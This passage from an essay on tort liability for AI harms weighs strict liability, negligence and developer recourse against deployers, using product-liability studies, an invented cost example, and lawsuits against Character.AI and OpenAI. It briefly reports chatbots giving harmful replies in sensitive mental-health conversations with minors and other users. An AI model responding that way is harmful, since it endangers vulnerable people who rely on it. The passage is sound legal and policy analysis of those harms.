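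Liability can also make prices reflect danger, so that people buy fewer dangerous products, and it compensates victims. Polinsky and Shavell reply that legal costs can push prices too high and that many victims already have insurance. They also point out that each dollar a victim receives costs, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) object that a few studies of a few products cannot support such a broad conclusion. They also see product liability as a way for people to hold a company to account when it has wronged them, which an insurance payment does not do. Polinsky and Shavell answered that scepticism was still justified. More accident statistics could settle the disagreement about the evidence, but not the one about what the law is for.

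The sceptical argument applies poorly to AI. Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability may be desirable where market forces and regulation are weak, and both are weak for AI agents that harm strangers. AI developers face few binding federal safety rules, whereas an aircraft maker must get the Federal Aviation Administration to approve its design before selling the aircraft.

The argument is stronger for users, who can switch chatbots if they know which ones are dangerous. But chats are private, unlike plane crashes, and much of what the public knows about the chats in *Raine* and the Florida State University case comes from the complaints. Lawsuits can therefore give customers information they need to put pressure on a company.

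### What AI developers changed after lawsuits

AI companies have changed their products after lawsuits, but no published study seems to have measured how much the lawsuits contributed. In October 2024, Character.AI announced new protections on the day Megan Garcia's suit became public. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s followed in October 2025.

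Both companies also faced other pressures at the time. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies, including these two, about how their chatbots affect children. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October, and later that month senators proposed banning such chatbots for minors. The cases also received heavy news coverage.

Publicity can change products too. In *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, Galasso and Luo found that after US news reports of patients receiving radiation overdoses from medical scanners, scanner makers put much more effort into radiation safety than into other qualities, as measured by their patents. So if a chatbot becomes safer after a well-publicised lawsuit, that is weak evidence that liability caused the improvement.

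A researcher could run the same prompts on successive versions of several models and check whether behaviour named in lawsuits improved faster than equally notorious behaviour that nobody had sued over. But the study could include only a few developers, and those that had not been sued might still react to the lawsuits, as the device makers' competitors did.

The changes so far include visible safeguards and changes to training. A court can easily check for precautions such as parental controls, age limits and pop-ups. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that new training had reduced undesirable replies in sensitive mental health conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI ran these tests itself, on a problem that lawsuits had already identified, so they do not show that liability encourages work on failures nobody has noticed yet.

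### Evidence for and against the calculated ranking

The device study supports making developers liable instead of shielding them, because the firms that faced lawsuits later made safer products. It does not show that strict liability works better than negligence, since plaintiffs usually plead both.

The aircraft study supports letting a developer recover its losses from a careless deployer, because people took more care when they could not pass the cost of an accident to the manufacturer. But the benefit may be smaller than in the invented example, where monitoring halves the risk that remains after alignment work, from 2% to 1%. If monitoring cut the 2% risk by only 11%, as in the aircraft study, it would prevent $0.22m of expected harm a year and would not be worth its $0.6m cost. The reduction could be larger for deployers, because pilots already had a strong reason to be careful.

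The implant study is the main evidence against the ranking. DuPont's recourse against Vitek was worthless because Vitek was bankrupt. In the example, a deployer that has no money and does not monitor its agent raises the developer's yearly cost from $2.2m to $3.2m. The developer would stop supplying such a deployer if its agent brought in less than $3.2m a year, unless the deployer bought insurance. Several polymer suppliers that stayed in the market demanded proof of insurance for this reason.

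There is also some evidence that companies respond to liability by leaving risky work to small firms, as a developer might leave it to a poorly funded subsidiary. Ringleb and Wiggins found in 1990 that rising liability appeared to have increased the number of small firms in hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980.

Legal expenses could also change the ranking. Under strict liability with recourse, victims in the example receive an average of $1.0m a year. If legal expenses are at least as large, as Polinsky and Shavell report for product liability generally, the total yearly cost rises from $2.8m to at least $3.8m. Negligence costs $3.6m when the court can observe only monitoring, so negligence would be cheaper if nobody sued under it. But victims would sue, because they cannot know beforehand whether the companies were careful, and there would be three times as many accidents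 under negligence. If legal expenses per accident were the same under both rules, strict liability with recourse would still be cheaper.

Legal expenses are also likely to take up a smaller share of a $100m claim than of an ordinary one, so they are a much better argument against using lawsuits for small losses, such as the C$650 that Air Canada had to pay Jake Moffatt.
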